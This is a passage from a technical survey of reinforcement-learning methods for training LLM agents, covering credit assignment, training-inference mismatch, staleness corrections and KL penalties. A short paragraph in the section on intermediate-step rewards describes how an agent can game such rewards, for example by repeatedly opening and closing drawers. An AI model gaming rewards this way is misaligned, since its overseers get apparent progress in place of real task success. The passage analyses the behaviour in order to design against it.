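Most of the stability came from switching to PPO, since token-level PPO also avoided every crash. Moving from token-level to turn-level PPO helped mainly on Sokoban. The gains on WebShop were only 0.01 to 0.03, and the paper reports no spread across seeds for them. Turning off Qwen3's long reasoning made a much larger difference on WebShop. GRPO scored 0.78 without it, while Turn-PPO scored 0.55 with it.

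On WebShop, GRPO also trained on 16 questions per batch with 16 attempts at each, while PPO trained on 256 questions per batch with one attempt at each. The Sokoban comparison is fairer because all methods used 32 puzzles per batch with 16 attempts at each.

Turn-PPO also clips whole turns, using the product of each turn's importance ratios (the next section covers such products). It clipped far more often than token-level PPO, so some of its improvement over token-level PPO may come from skipping large updates rather than from better credit assignment. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025), released at about the same time, also combines turn-level ratios with turn-level credit.

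A trainer can also combine turn-level and token-level credit. Wang and colleagues found that a two-level form of GAE improved PPO on Sokoban. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses GAE to set the average credit for each turn, then adjusts credit among the turn's tokens without changing that average.

### When a critic helps and when it hurts

A critic helps when it can tell promising positions from poor ones. With $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=1$, the advantage is the final reward $R$ minus the prediction $V$, so a natural check is

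$$1-\frac{\mathbb E[(R-V)^2]}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}$$

on new episodes. A value of 1 means perfect predictions, and a negative value means that always predicting the average reward would be more accurate. At a success rate of 25%, for example, the reward variance is 0.1875. A critic with a mean squared error of 0.25 therefore scores −0.33. Trainers should compute this separately for early and late turns, because a critic that recognises success only near the end doesn't help with early decisions.

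In RAGEN, PPO was more stable than GRPO on Bandit and Sokoban but not on the more random Frozen Lake. Wang and colleagues suggest that the critic estimated values poorly on Frozen Lake because similar-looking positions led to very different outcomes, but they didn't measure the critic's error.

Randomness alone shouldn't make a critic useless, because a good critic predicts the average outcome. It can also assign a low value to a bad position so that later moves aren't penalised for it, which GRPO can't do. In the much less random version of the puzzle in *RAGEN-2*, GRPO's peak without filtering was still slightly higher than PPO's, so something other than random moves may make the puzzle hard for the critic.

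Feng and colleagues' results also vary with model size. On ALFWorld, PPO trailed GRPO by 18.4 points with the smaller model but led by 2.8 with the larger one, and the 2.8-point lead is within the spread across seeds. They used the same hyperparameters for all the reinforcement-learning methods, which may have put PPO at a disadvantage. In the *Turn-PPO* experiments, the critic's learning rate had to be five to ten times the policy's, and even small changes to either rate could make training fail.

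The case for a critic is strongest when episodes take a lot of time or compute, because PPO can learn from a single attempt per prompt. GRPO is the safer starting point when the critic fails the check above or there isn't enough memory to train one.

### How an agent can learn to avoid its tools

More samples won't correct a credit error that consistently points the same way. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes such an error in a version of GRPO that counts each episode's reward once per turn when computing the mean and standard deviation. If failed episodes contain more tool-call tokens per turn than successful ones, the total credit on those tokens is negative:

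$$C_{\text{tool}}=\frac{M\sigma}{N}\,(\bar m^+-\bar m^-)$$

$M$ is the number of turns in the group, $N$ is the number of tokens the model wrote, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over turns. $\bar m^+$ and $\bar m^-$ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in successes and failures.

Suppose six successful episodes have two turns each, with 20 tool-call tokens per turn, while two failed episodes have six turns each, with 50 tool-call tokens per turn. There are 12 successful and 12 failed turns, so the advantage is +1 for each successful turn and −1 for each failed turn. Summed over tokens, the successes contribute +240 and the failures −600. The total is −360 before division by $N$, even though three-quarters of the episodes succeeded.

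Retries make the imbalance worse. When a call fails, the agent tends to try again, which adds tool-call tokens and makes the episode longer. If the final answer is wrong, a successful repair receives the same penalty as the failed call. Averaging the loss over all tokens gives long failed episodes more weight, and this weighting turned positive tool credit negative in 73.6% of batches.

In the paper's run with Qwen2.5-3B on maths problems, accuracy rose and then fell below that of a model trained without tools. The agent kept calling its code interpreter at about the same rate, but fewer of those calls succeeded. In a separate comparison, a model trained with ReTool increasingly answered without calling the tool. Trainers should therefore log both how often the agent calls tools and how often the calls work.

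The formula sums the token weights, not the gradients. Because gradients can reinforce or cancel each other, negative total credit doesn't guarantee that tool calls become less likely. Negative credit is also sometimes appropriate, because an agent that fails more often when it calls a tool may need to call it less. The harm comes from penalising good calls along with bad ones, much like the likelihood displacement described in the previous section.

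The paper's remedy, TACA, raises the advantages of all tool-call tokens in a group by the same amount until their average is no longer negative. In the example, this adds 0.43 to each, giving +1.43 in successes and −0.57 in failures. TACA also compares the average rewards of attempts with and without tools and adjusts the tokens that begin a tool call or a direct answer. Finally, it trains the model to reproduce tool calls from earlier successful episodes.

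TACA raised average accuracy on six maths test sets from 28.6% to 33.2% with Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 39.9% to 43.5% with the 3B model and from 42.6% to 46.0% with the 7B model. Removing any one component of TACA when training the 1.5B model lowered accuracy by about 3 points. SimpleTIR's void-turn filter did slightly worse than the GRPO baseline on the two models it was tested on, so empty turns were probably not the main problem in those runs.

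The WebShop evidence is weaker. With the 1.5B model, TACA reached 67.2%, compared with 56.8% for GRPO and 65.0% for GiGPO. Those baseline figures match the ones Feng and colleagues published, and GiGPO without division by the standard deviation had already reached 67.4%.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

A trainer can also score actions as they happen. Huo and colleagues' method, EFCA, uses the environment's messages over several timescales. In ALFWorld, "Nothing happens" counts as −1 and a message such as "You open ..." counts as +1. The method also looks back over the most recent steps and applies a penalty if all of them drew negative messages, or a smaller one if none drew a positive message. It combines these scores into $C_t$ and reweights the discounted return from the final outcome:

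$$\tilde R_t=\operatorname{clip}(1+\lambda C_t,\,w_{\min},\,w_{\max})\,R_t$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reweighting and is unrelated to the $\lambda$ in GAE. With the best-scoring settings, a useful-looking action gets a weight of 1.6 and an ineffective one gets 0.4, before any clipping. A redundant action in a successful episode can therefore get less credit. But if a failed episode has a return of zero, it stays zero under any weight, so EFCA does little to credit good actions in failed episodes.

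EFCA reached 95.3% on ALFWorld with Qwen2.5-1.5B, compared with 92.0% for HGPO, the step-level method it builds on. The ablations are puzzling because using only the immediate message scored 91.0% and using only the recent history scored 91.4%, both slightly below no reweighting. On WebShop, EFCA succeeded in 75.9% of tasks, compared with 78.7% for GraphGPO, another step-level method. The 7B comparison with HGPO is unreliable because the results table lists identical HGPO scores for both model sizes.

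An agent can exploit any reward for intermediate steps. If each opened drawer added 0.1 to the reward, opening and closing one drawer ten times would earn as much as finishing a task worth 1. EFCA reduces this risk because its weights multiply the outcome reward, so they add nothing in an episode with no reward. But an agent that eventually succeeds can still get extra credit for opening unnecessary drawers. The average weight rose to about 1.4–1.5 during training, which Huo and colleagues interpret as a sign of more useful actions. The average would also rise if the agent learned to trigger positive messages.

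A safer design rewards changes in a progress score instead of individual events. Opening a drawer might add 0.1, but closing it would subtract 0.1, so repeatedly opening and closing it would earn nothing. The score still has to measure real progress, and trainers should check that success on held-out tasks rises with it.

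## Training on episodes the current policy would not produce

Even well-assigned credit can mislead an update if a different policy wrote the episode. The policy that produced an episode can differ from the one the update assumes in three ways:

- *Staleness:* the weights have changed since sampling, because the trainer reuses old episodes or keeps updating while agents are still working.
- *Training–inference mismatch:* the sampling software and the training software compute different probabilities from the same weights.
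- *Context mismatch:* the agent's software shortened the history during the episode, but the trainer rebuilds it in full.

Let $c$ be the context the model read when it sampled token $a$, and let $x$ be the context the trainer uses for the same token. The ratio between the current probability and the sampling probability then splits into three factors:

$$\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{sample}}_{\text{old}}(a\mid c)}=\underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_\theta(a\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)}}_{\text{staleness}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(a\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(a\mid c)}}_{\text{context}}\times\underbrace{\frac{\pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(a\mid c)}{\pi^{\text{sample}}_{\text{old}}(a\mid c)}}_{\text{software}}$$

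Suppose the sampling software gave a token probability 0.50. With the same weights and context, the training software computes 0.48. It computes 0.30 when given the full history instead, and 0.33 with that history after a few updates. The probability has therefore changed by a factor of 0.96 from the software, 0.625 from the context and 1.10 from the updates, for a product of 0.66. Many trainers recompute the old probability using the training software and the full history, so their importance ratio contains only the 1.10. That is well inside PPO's clip range, and the update treats the token as almost on-policy.

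### How small errors add up

The ratio for a whole episode is the product of its token ratios, so its logarithm is the sum of the token log-ratios. If the log-ratios are independent with a standard deviation of 0.02 (about 2% per token), their sum over 10,000 tokens has a standard deviation of $0.02\times\sqrt{10{,}000}=2$. A change of one standard deviation multiplies or divides the episode's ratio by about 7.4.

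The average ratio over sampled episodes must still be 1. If the errors are normally distributed, most long episodes therefore have a ratio well below 1 and a few have a very large one. The table shows the effect of weighting each episode by its ratio.

| Tokens in the episode | Standard deviation of the log-ratio | Median weight | Effective sample from 1,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2 | 0.98 | 961 |
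| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 670 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.14 | 18 |

Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows only with the square root of the length, while the sum of errors in the same direction grows in proportion to the length.

### Two programs, one set of weights

Trainers usually sample episodes with fast inference software such as vLLM and compute gradients with separate training software. The two programs carry out the same calculation differently, so they round differently, and the errors accumulate over a long response. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, attribute this mismatch to BF16, the 16-bit number format that most trainers use. FP16 also uses 16 bits but is more precise. The smallest number above 1 that it can represent is 1.00098, compared with 1.0078 for BF16. Qi and colleagues measured a mismatch over whole responses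 that was about 24 times smaller with FP16.

FP16 covers a much narrower range of values, so small gradients can round to zero. Standard training software prevents this by multiplying the loss by a large factor before computing the gradients, then dividing the gradients by the same factor.

The mismatch is larger in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found that the two programs sometimes choose different subnetworks for the same token. Most tokens still get nearly the same probability from both programs, but a few get very different ones.

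*LongCat-Next* (2026), a technical report on a multimodal model, found that a severe mismatch between sampling and training probabilities for one or a few tokens often triggered collapse. A token could have a probability above 0.4 in the sampling software but only about 0.01 in training, while the probabilities of the other tokens in the sequence differed by about 0.001. Entropy and gradient norms surged as such sequences became more common. Strict filtering kept these sequences out of the updates.

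*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the mismatch grows with gradient noise during training, rather than being a fixed numerical fault. Its method lowers the learning rate when responses suddenly get longer, which stabilised training and reduced the mismatch. Qi and colleagues' own runs partly support this view, because the mismatch grew before each collapse although the number format stayed the same. Rounding probably causes the initial error and training then amplifies it, in which case both remedies could work.

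### What each correction fixes

Let $k$ be the software factor for one token, which is the probability the training software computes for the token under the old policy, divided by its sampling probability. Most corrections multiply the token's gradient by some version of $k$.

| Correction | Weight on the gradient | What it corrects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO's per-token clip | None for $k$; the clip acts on the staleness factor | Part of the drift since the trainer's old policy | Ignores the software mismatch and drops some gradients |
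| Truncated importance sampling | $\min(k, C)$ | Mismatch in each next token | Underweights tokens above the cap $C$ and ignores the mismatch in earlier text |
| Token masking | $k$ inside a fixed band, otherwise 0 | The same, without the extreme tokens | The model learns nothing from masked tokens |
| Whole-episode ratio | Product of every $k$ | The full software mismatch, without bias | Variance grows rapidly with length |
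| Episode masking | The same product if it is at most $C$, otherwise 0 | The same, without the largest ratios | Loses whole episodes |

Correcting each token separately is not enough, because the trained policy may also be more or less likely to produce the text before that token. Let $k$ be a token's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated the episode. If an episode has two tokens, each with $k=0.8$, its weight should be $0.8^2=0.64$, but a token-level correction gives each token a weight of 0.8. With 100 such tokens, the correct weight is about $2\times10^{-10}$.

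Episode masking can also remove a much larger share of the total weight than of the episodes. In the 10,000-token example, a cap of 3 removes only about 6% of the episodes, but those episodes carry about 67% of the weight, so the remaining sample is badly biased as a representation of the current policy. At 1,000 tokens, the same cap removes 2% of the episodes and about 8% of the weight.

Qi and colleagues compared several corrections in two training frameworks, VeRL and Oat, using 1,460 maths problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time. A sound training method should reach nearly 100% on these problems.

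| Method | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, BF16 | 73% (VeRL), 84% (Oat) | Collapsed early |
| GRPO with token-level truncation, BF16 | 82% (VeRL), 88% (Oat) | Collapsed later |
| GRPO with episode masking, BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 for sampling and training | 99% | Stable |

Yao and colleagues introduced the token-level truncation in 2025, and Liu and colleagues proposed the episode masking later that year. Qi and colleagues estimate that either method adds about 25% to the training compute, because the trainer needs an extra pass over the data to compute the old probabilities. BF16 training was also stable when the sampling software used a 32-bit format, but sampling then took nearly three times as long.

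These were single-turn problems with a context of 8,000 tokens. Agent episodes are often longer, so an exact correction over the whole episode should be harder to use, and an accurate number format should help more.

### Why a fixed cap can do harm

Yu and colleagues show that the same disagreement has very different effects on $k$ for confident and uncertain tokens. If $p$ is the training software's probability and $e^{\varepsilon}$ is the factor by which its odds for the token exceed the sampling software's odds, then

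$$k=p+(1-p)\,e^{\varepsilon}$$

Suppose the two programs' odds for each token differ by a factor of 3. A token with $p=0.99$ gets $k=1.02$, while a token with $p=0.10$ gets $k=2.8$. A cap of 2 lowers only the second token's $k$, although the odds differ by the same factor for both. The bias therefore mostly affects uncertain tokens, which include many of an agent's real choices.

The paper's method, CIS, caps the odds factor at 3.3 instead. This limits $k$ to $1+2.3(1-p)$, which is 1.02 for the confident token and 3.07 for the uncertain one, so CIS trims neither token in the example.

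The experiments used three mixture-of-experts models, each trained on grade-school maths with three seeds per method. The table gives average accuracy on five maths tests for Qwen1.5-MoE, which scored 28.9% before training.

| Correction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 31.0% |
| Exact $k$ for each token | 32.5% |
| Token cap at 2 | 31.4% |
| Token cap at 1.13 | 8.9% |
| Token masking (IcePop) | 34.2% |
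| Episode masking | 31.2% |
| FP16 | 31.0% |
| CIS | 34.8% |

The cap of 1.13 trimmed about as many tokens as CIS (4.3% against 3.8%), but the model's performance collapsed. A badly chosen correction can therefore be much worse than none. Raising the smallest weights in CIS was just as harmful, and the average score was 6.0%. Those weights belong to tokens that the sampling software produced too often, like the one in *LongCat-Next*, so raising them restores the error. This can't be the whole explanation, because the uncorrected run gave those tokens full weight and still scored 31.0%.

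CIS scored highest on all three models, but it beat token masking by only 0.6 points on this one, and masking is simpler. FP16 gave almost no benefit here, although Qi and colleagues found that it made training more stable on another mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Higher precision reduces mismatches in which subnetworks are selected but doesn't eliminate them. Anyone training a mixture-of-experts model should measure the mismatch under FP16 before relying on FP16.

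### Reusing old episodes

The simplest source of staleness is making several updates from the same episodes. Wang and colleagues tested this in RAGEN by training agents on Sokoban and using each set of episodes for one, five or ten consecutive updates. Agents trained on fresh episodes learned faster and generalised better to other puzzles.

Staleness may not explain all of that difference. An agent that reuses each set ten times sees a tenth as many episodes in the same number of updates, so it also trains on less varied data. To separate the two effects, a trainer could collect a large set of episodes at once, split it across ten updates, and use each episode only once. The later updates would then use stale episodes but no repeated ones.

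### Asynchronous training

Sampling takes so long in agent training that there is a strong incentive to accept stale episodes. *PEARL* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to fix software bugs in one experiment, and rollouts took 81.8% of the total time even with four times as many GPUs for sampling as for training. If the trainer waits for a complete batch, most of the hardware sits idle while the slowest agents finish. *Asynchronous training* avoids this by sampling and updating at the same time. Frameworks such as AReaL and ROLL support it and limit how old the sampling weights may be.

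GRPO is poorly suited to this arrangement because it can't compute an advantage until every attempt in a group has finished. Suppose seven of eight attempts finish in 10 minutes and the eighth takes an hour. If the trainer updates the policy every five minutes, it will make ten more updates before it can use the seven finished attempts.

In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) avoid waiting for other attempts at the same prompt by sampling only one and using a critic to compute the advantage. Their method, SAO, also stores the probability the sampling software gave each token and uses it as the denominator of the importance ratio. The ratio therefore reflects both stale weights and differences between the sampling and training software. The trainer doesn't need to keep old versions of the weights, so this also works when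 several versions contributed to one episode.

SAO then masks every token whose ratio lies outside a fixed band, from 0.7 to 6 for maths and from 0.2 to 4 for coding. Unlike PPO's clip, SAO applies both limits whether the episode succeeded or failed. The earlier token with a ratio of 100 in a failed episode therefore gets no gradient under SAO, whereas PPO left its gradient unclipped. This prevents the spike, but it also means the failed episode can't push that token's probability back down.

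Hou and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to solve maths problems with Python and, separately, to fix software bugs. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 | 23.0 |
| GRPO, before it collapsed | 84.2 | 54.8 | – |
| GRPO with the band | 93.5 | 70.8 | 27.0 |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 29.8 |

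Standard GRPO collapsed at about step 160, and VAPO, which has a critic but not the band, collapsed at about step 90. GRPO with the band remained stable, so the band seems to account for most of the stability. SAO trained stably for about 1,000 steps and outperformed GRPO with the band after about step 400.

Fresher episodes alone don't explain SAO's further gain. A version that made one attempt per prompt but replaced the critic with the average of the prompt's last eight rewards reached only 79.8% on AIME 2025. The critic needed extensive pretraining and two updates for every policy update. Hou and colleagues report that SAO also helped train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, but they give no comparison at that scale.

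*Li²SAO* (2026), a follow-up to SAO released in October, loads new weights between the steps of an episode. Its coding agents can take up to 300 turns in an hour, so the last turn may come from a much newer policy than the first. A single version number for the whole episode is then useless for measuring staleness, so the trainer has to record one for each turn.

### Is there a staleness threshold?

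In the SAO work, Hou and colleagues report no threshold for how many updates old an episode can be before training on it becomes dangerous. They give the steps at which runs collapsed but don't compare runs with different amounts of staleness. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless describes the result as a collapse beyond a staleness threshold.

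Nijkamp and colleagues had an AI agent reproduce the result in about 40 experiments over ten days, using 2,215 GPU-hours, with a person checking on it once a day. At both model sizes, training without a correction collapsed once staleness passed a threshold, while training with the correction remained stable. This supports the direction of the effect, but the paper is mainly about the agent and doesn't give a value for the threshold. Nijkamp and colleagues also call the correction "decoupled", Hou and colleagues' name for the more complicated scheme that SAO replaces, so the two studies may not have tested exactly the same method.

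No single threshold is likely to hold across setups, because ten small updates can change the policy less than one large one. The number of updates therefore needs to be read together with the log-ratios. The reproduction measured the actual staleness instead of relying on the requested limit. This practice is worth copying, because a run that allows a lag of eight updates but receives every episode after one update doesn't test training at a lag of eight.

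### A shortened history rebuilt in full

Some agents drop or summarise earlier turns when the history gets too long. If the trainer then joins all the original turns into one transcript, it computes the probability of each response given text the model didn't read when it wrote that response. A search query that was sensible after a short summary may be assigned a low probability after the full history.

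*RTPO* (August 2026) treats this context mismatch as one of three linked sources of instability, along with the single reward that all turns share and the drift that occurs when short episodes update the policy before long ones finish. It measures the mismatch as the geometric mean of each token's probability in training divided by its probability in sampling. With GRPO on maths tasks, this mean ratio started at 0.89 and rose to 0.97 after 30 steps. On knowledge tasks, it rose only from about 0.80 to 0.83 after 14 steps.

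A mean per-token ratio of 0.89 is far more serious than rounding noise because the errors mostly have the same sign and therefore compound. Over 100 tokens, the product is $0.89^{100}\approx 0.000009$, which no practical cap on the ratio can correct. *RTPO* instead saves the exact context for every turn and uses it when training on that turn, which kept the ratio at 1.0.

The method deals with the other two problems by training in reverse. It first samples a complete episode and saves the environment's state at every turn. It then returns to the last turn, samples several responses from the saved state, compares their final rewards and updates the policy. It repeats this for each earlier turn, working back to the first, and uses the updated policy to finish the episode after each response. The responses in each comparison therefore start from the same state, and the latest policy generates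 their continuations.

Sampling alternative continuations from every turn takes a lot of generation. For a ten-turn episode with seven alternatives at each turn, the continuations can total up to $7\times(10+9+\dots+1)=385$ turns, plus ten for the original episode, compared with 80 turns for eight ordinary attempts. The environment must also allow the trainer to return to a saved state, which is easy for a calculator but not for a live website.

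The study trained Qwen3-8B with a calculator and web search. The table gives the average score on all eight benchmarks, then the average on four maths sets (AMC23, AIME24, AIME25 and MATH500) with a shortened and a full history. SeeUPO is another method that updates turn by turn.

| Method | All benchmarks, shortened | Maths, shortened | Maths, full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 37.0 | 20.0 | – |
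| GRPO | 53.7 | 42.5 | – |
| SeeUPO | 57.7 | 48.8 | 76.3 |
| RTPO | 61.7 | 53.4 | 79.1 |

The paper reports improvements of 21.50% over GRPO and 10.76% over SeeUPO, but these figures come from subtracting each baseline's percentage gain over the untrained model from that of the paper's method. Compared directly, the method scores 8.0 points higher than GRPO and 4.0 points higher than SeeUPO, which are relative gains of 15% and 7%.

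Keeping the full history raised maths scores by more than 25 points for both SeeUPO and RTPO. RTPO had no context mismatch in either setting and gained almost as much as SeeUPO, so removing the mismatch can't explain most of the gain. The shortened history probably left out information the model needed. With the full history, RTPO led ARPO, a method that branches its rollouts, by only one point.

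Another test compared fresh continuations with old ones that the trainer reweighted. With fresh continuations, the agent found the answer to 30 of 103 questions on GAIA, against 24 with old ones. It also did better on XBench (15 against 8 of 100) and WebWalkerQA (19 against 12 of 200), but slightly worse on HLE (254 against 261 of 2,096). The differences are modest, and the main comparison measures accuracy, not how long each method trains before collapsing. Saving the exact context is the best-supported part of the method, and a trainer can adopt it without the reverse-order sampling.

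### A test to run before the first update

A trainer can measure the software and context mismatch before training begins. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) defines the quantity to log for each token:

$$\delta_t=\log \pi^{\text{train}}_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)-\log \pi^{\text{sample}}_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t)$$

1. Load the same weights into both programs and sample a few dozen full-length episodes. Use temperature 1 and no top-p filter, as Qi and colleagues did, because other settings change the sampling probabilities.
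2. Save the token numbers, their log-probabilities at sampling and the exact context of every turn. Saving only the text is risky, since converting it back can produce different tokens.
3. Compute the log-probabilities of the same tokens with the training software, on the saved contexts and before any update. Subtract to get $\delta_t$ for the tokens the model wrote.
4. Repeat the calculation on the transcript that the training code would normally build. Any additional difference comes from the context.

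The average can hide large differences on individual tokens. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* found small average differences in batches where the two probabilities for some tokens differed by as much as 1.0, the largest difference possible. The largest differences and the sum of $\delta_t$ over each episode are therefore also important to check.

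| Result | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Small differences centred near zero | Rounding | FP16, if the sums over whole episodes are large |
| A few tokens whose probabilities differ by 0.4 or more | Different subnetworks in a mixture-of-experts model, or a numerical fault | Make both programs use the same subnetworks, or mask these tokens |
| Differences that appear only with the rebuilt transcript | Shortened history or a different chat template | Train on the saved contexts |
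| Large differences on most tokens from the first turn | Different weights or sampling settings | Fix the setup before training |

With independent errors of 0.02 per token, the average $\delta_t$ should be about −0.0002. An average of −0.1 therefore points to a systematic fault, even though PPO's clip would accept the corresponding ratio of 0.90.

The test is worth repeating at regular checkpoints because the mismatch can grow before a collapse. During asynchronous training, the trainer can also compare the current policy's probabilities with the saved ones just before each update and group the differences by the number of updates since sampling. If the differences widen sharply after four updates, for example, the trainer can use four as the staleness limit for that run.

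## KL penalties, clipping and entropy control

Trainers limit policy drift with a KL penalty and clipping, and some add an entropy bonus to keep the policy's outputs varied. The evidence on the KL penalty conflicts. Removing it helped the small agents in RAGEN but hurt a larger agent that was trained on the same 90 tasks throughout.

### What the KL penalty does to a token

With the KL estimate from *DeepSeekMath*, often called k3, and an importance ratio of 1, the penalty changes a token's advantage from $\hat A$ to

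$$\hat A+\beta\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1\right)$$

The table shows the amount it adds.

| Token's probability compared with the reference | $\beta=0.0001$ | $\beta=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as high | −0.00005 | −0.005 |
| A tenth as high | +0.0009 | +0.09 |
| 1/10,000 as high | +1.0 | +100 |

The penalty does little to stop a token from becoming more likely, because its downward push never exceeds $\beta$. But it pushes strongly upward when the policy samples a token whose probability has fallen nearly to zero. Averaged over the policy's own samples, the penalty has the same effect as training the policy to copy the reference model's next-token choices. A small $\beta$ can therefore help keep rare tokens from disappearing, but a large one can cause a gradient spike. If the penalty added 100 to a token's advantage, for example, that would be about 38 times the largest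 advantage GRPO gives in a group of eight with rewards of 0 or 1.

### RAGEN's case for removing it

Wang and colleagues used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.001 in their original trainer. When they removed the penalty from PPO's objective but kept the entropy bonus, success rates rose and training stayed stable for longer, as mentioned earlier. They attribute this to the policy's freedom to explore further from the initial model.

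They used a different KL estimate from the one above, $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, known as k1, and their formula places the penalty directly in the objective. If the code does the same, the penalty only subtracts 0.001 from every token's advantage when the importance ratio is 1, and its average gradient is zero. That effect seems too small to explain the improvement. Either the code subtracts the estimate from the reward, where it does restrain the policy, or some of the improvement was due to chance.

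### CANOPY's case for keeping it

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld with a recipe they call CANOPY. Every step ran 32 attempts at each of the 90 training tasks and made one update on all 2,880 episodes. Episodes could last up to 50 turns, and the reward was 1 only if the final state passed every test. The KL coefficient was 0.0001, the reference was the model before this training, and there was no entropy bonus.

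The model was retrained for 90 steps in each run, with one setting changed. The table shows measurements from the last step and average success over four attempts at each of 168 unseen tasks.

| Training run | Entropy | Gradient norm | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full recipe | 0.217 | 0.014 | 79.5% |
| Partial-credit reward | 0.194 | 0.018 | 77.7% |
| Loss averaged within each episode first | 0.140 | 0.019 | 74.1% |
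| Hardest tasks removed | 0.093 | 0.037 | 73.5% |
| No KL penalty | 0.038 | 47,000 | 72.5% |
| 8 attempts per task | 0.156 | 0.045 | 63.1% |
| Two updates per batch | 0.036 | 0.064 | 62.1% |

The runs with and without the KL penalty learned almost identically for the first half of training. After about step 70, entropy collapsed in the run without it, and success on a separate development set stalled at 81.6%, while the run with the penalty reached 87.3%. By then the model solved most training tasks on every attempt, so most groups gave no reward signal.

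An exploding importance ratio caused the spikes described earlier, but it can't have caused the gradient norm of 47,000, because this run made only one update per batch, which keeps the ratio at 1. Either the gradient grew as it passed back through the network, or there was a numerical fault.

Pu and colleagues ran each variant once, so a different training seed could change the size of the 7-point drop they saw without the KL penalty. The drop is still much larger than the error from test sampling, which they estimate at about 0.5 points.

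The penalty alone did not preserve entropy. The run with two updates per batch kept the penalty, but its entropy fell as far as it did in the run without the penalty. Pu and colleagues caution against blaming stale data for the two-update run's low score, because splitting the batch also doubled the number of updates, halved the data used for each one and changed the optimiser's running averages.

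A stronger KL penalty can also fail to prevent collapse. *T²PO* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used a coefficient of 0.01 for all methods on shopping and household tasks. In some baseline runs, success still dropped while the KL divergence and gradient norm exploded.

### What could reconcile the two results

The RAGEN and CANOPY experiments differ in much more than the penalty. The RAGEN column gives the main settings for its puzzle tasks.

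| Setting | RAGEN | CANOPY |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | Qwen3, 14 billion parameters |
| Tasks per step | 8 | All 90 in the pool |
| Attempts per task | 16 | 32 |
| Updates per batch | 4 | 1 |
| Updates in the whole run | Up to 800 | 90 |
| KL coefficient and estimate | 0.001, k1 | 0.0001, k3 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.001 | None |

After Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty, their objective still had an entropy bonus that rewarded varied output. This is an important difference from CANOPY, where the KL penalty was the only term that directly resisted a loss of variety.

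Whether training needs a KL penalty probably depends on the task pool too. Pu and colleagues argue that single-pass recipes such as DAPO can drop the penalty because fresh tasks keep giving the policy something new to explore. In CANOPY, the policy attempted each task 2,880 times. RAGEN's grid puzzles can vary more, although its Bandit task repeats the same choice. Pu and colleagues didn't test their explanation by removing the penalty with a larger pool. When they trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 5,639 software-repair tasks for about three passes, they kept the penalty and raised its coefficient to 0.01.

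Another possible explanation is the models' starting ability. A small model that rarely solves a puzzle gains little from staying close to its initial behaviour. Qwen3-14B solved 22.8% of the AppWorld test tasks before training, so its initial range of solutions was more worth preserving.

The number of updates alone can't explain the disagreement, because RAGEN's runs could include almost nine times as many as CANOPY's. A more useful comparison is how long each policy kept training after it had mastered most of its tasks. If CANOPY's training had stopped at step 60, the penalty would have looked unnecessary.

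The best way to settle the question is to train the same model separately on a small fixed pool and on a stream of fresh tasks, each with and without the penalty. The entropy bonus and updates per batch should stay the same, and each condition needs several seeds. Until then, a small k3 penalty makes sense for a small pool that the agent revisits often. With plenty of fresh tasks, it is reasonable to start without one and watch entropy and held-out success.

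### How clip-higher leaves room for rare tokens

PPO's usual clip stops raising a successful token's probability once it has risen by 20%, which is a small absolute change for a rare token. *Clip-higher*, introduced in *DAPO*, raises only the upper limit. Wang and colleagues set the upper limit to 28% and left the lower limit at 20%.

| Probability at sampling | Upper limit of 20% | Upper limit of 28% |
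|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 1.28% |
| 40% | 48% | 51.2% |
| 90% | Never reached | Never reached |

Suppose an agent tries an unusual search query whose first word had a probability of 1%, and the search succeeds. If every batch contained such a success and raised the word's probability exactly to the clipping limit, the probability would reach 50% after 22 batches with the usual clip and 16 with clip-higher. A word that already has a probability of 90% can rise to 100% in one batch under either setting, so the usual clip favours options that are already likely.

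Keeping the lower limit at 20% also protects rare tokens. In a failed episode, clipping stops updates to the 1% token from pushing its probability down further once it reaches 0.8%. With a lower limit of 28%, those updates could push it down to 0.72%. The probability can still fall past either limit, because one large step can overshoot and updates to other tokens can also change it.

In RAGEN, raising the upper clipping limit (clip-higher) increased success and prolonged stable training. But this setting has no effect with one update per batch. CANOPY logged no clipped tokens in any of its 90 steps, and even with two updates per batch, clipping affected only 0.15% of tokens on average. Trainers should check how often the upper limit takes effect before tuning it.

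### How a fixed entropy bonus can run away

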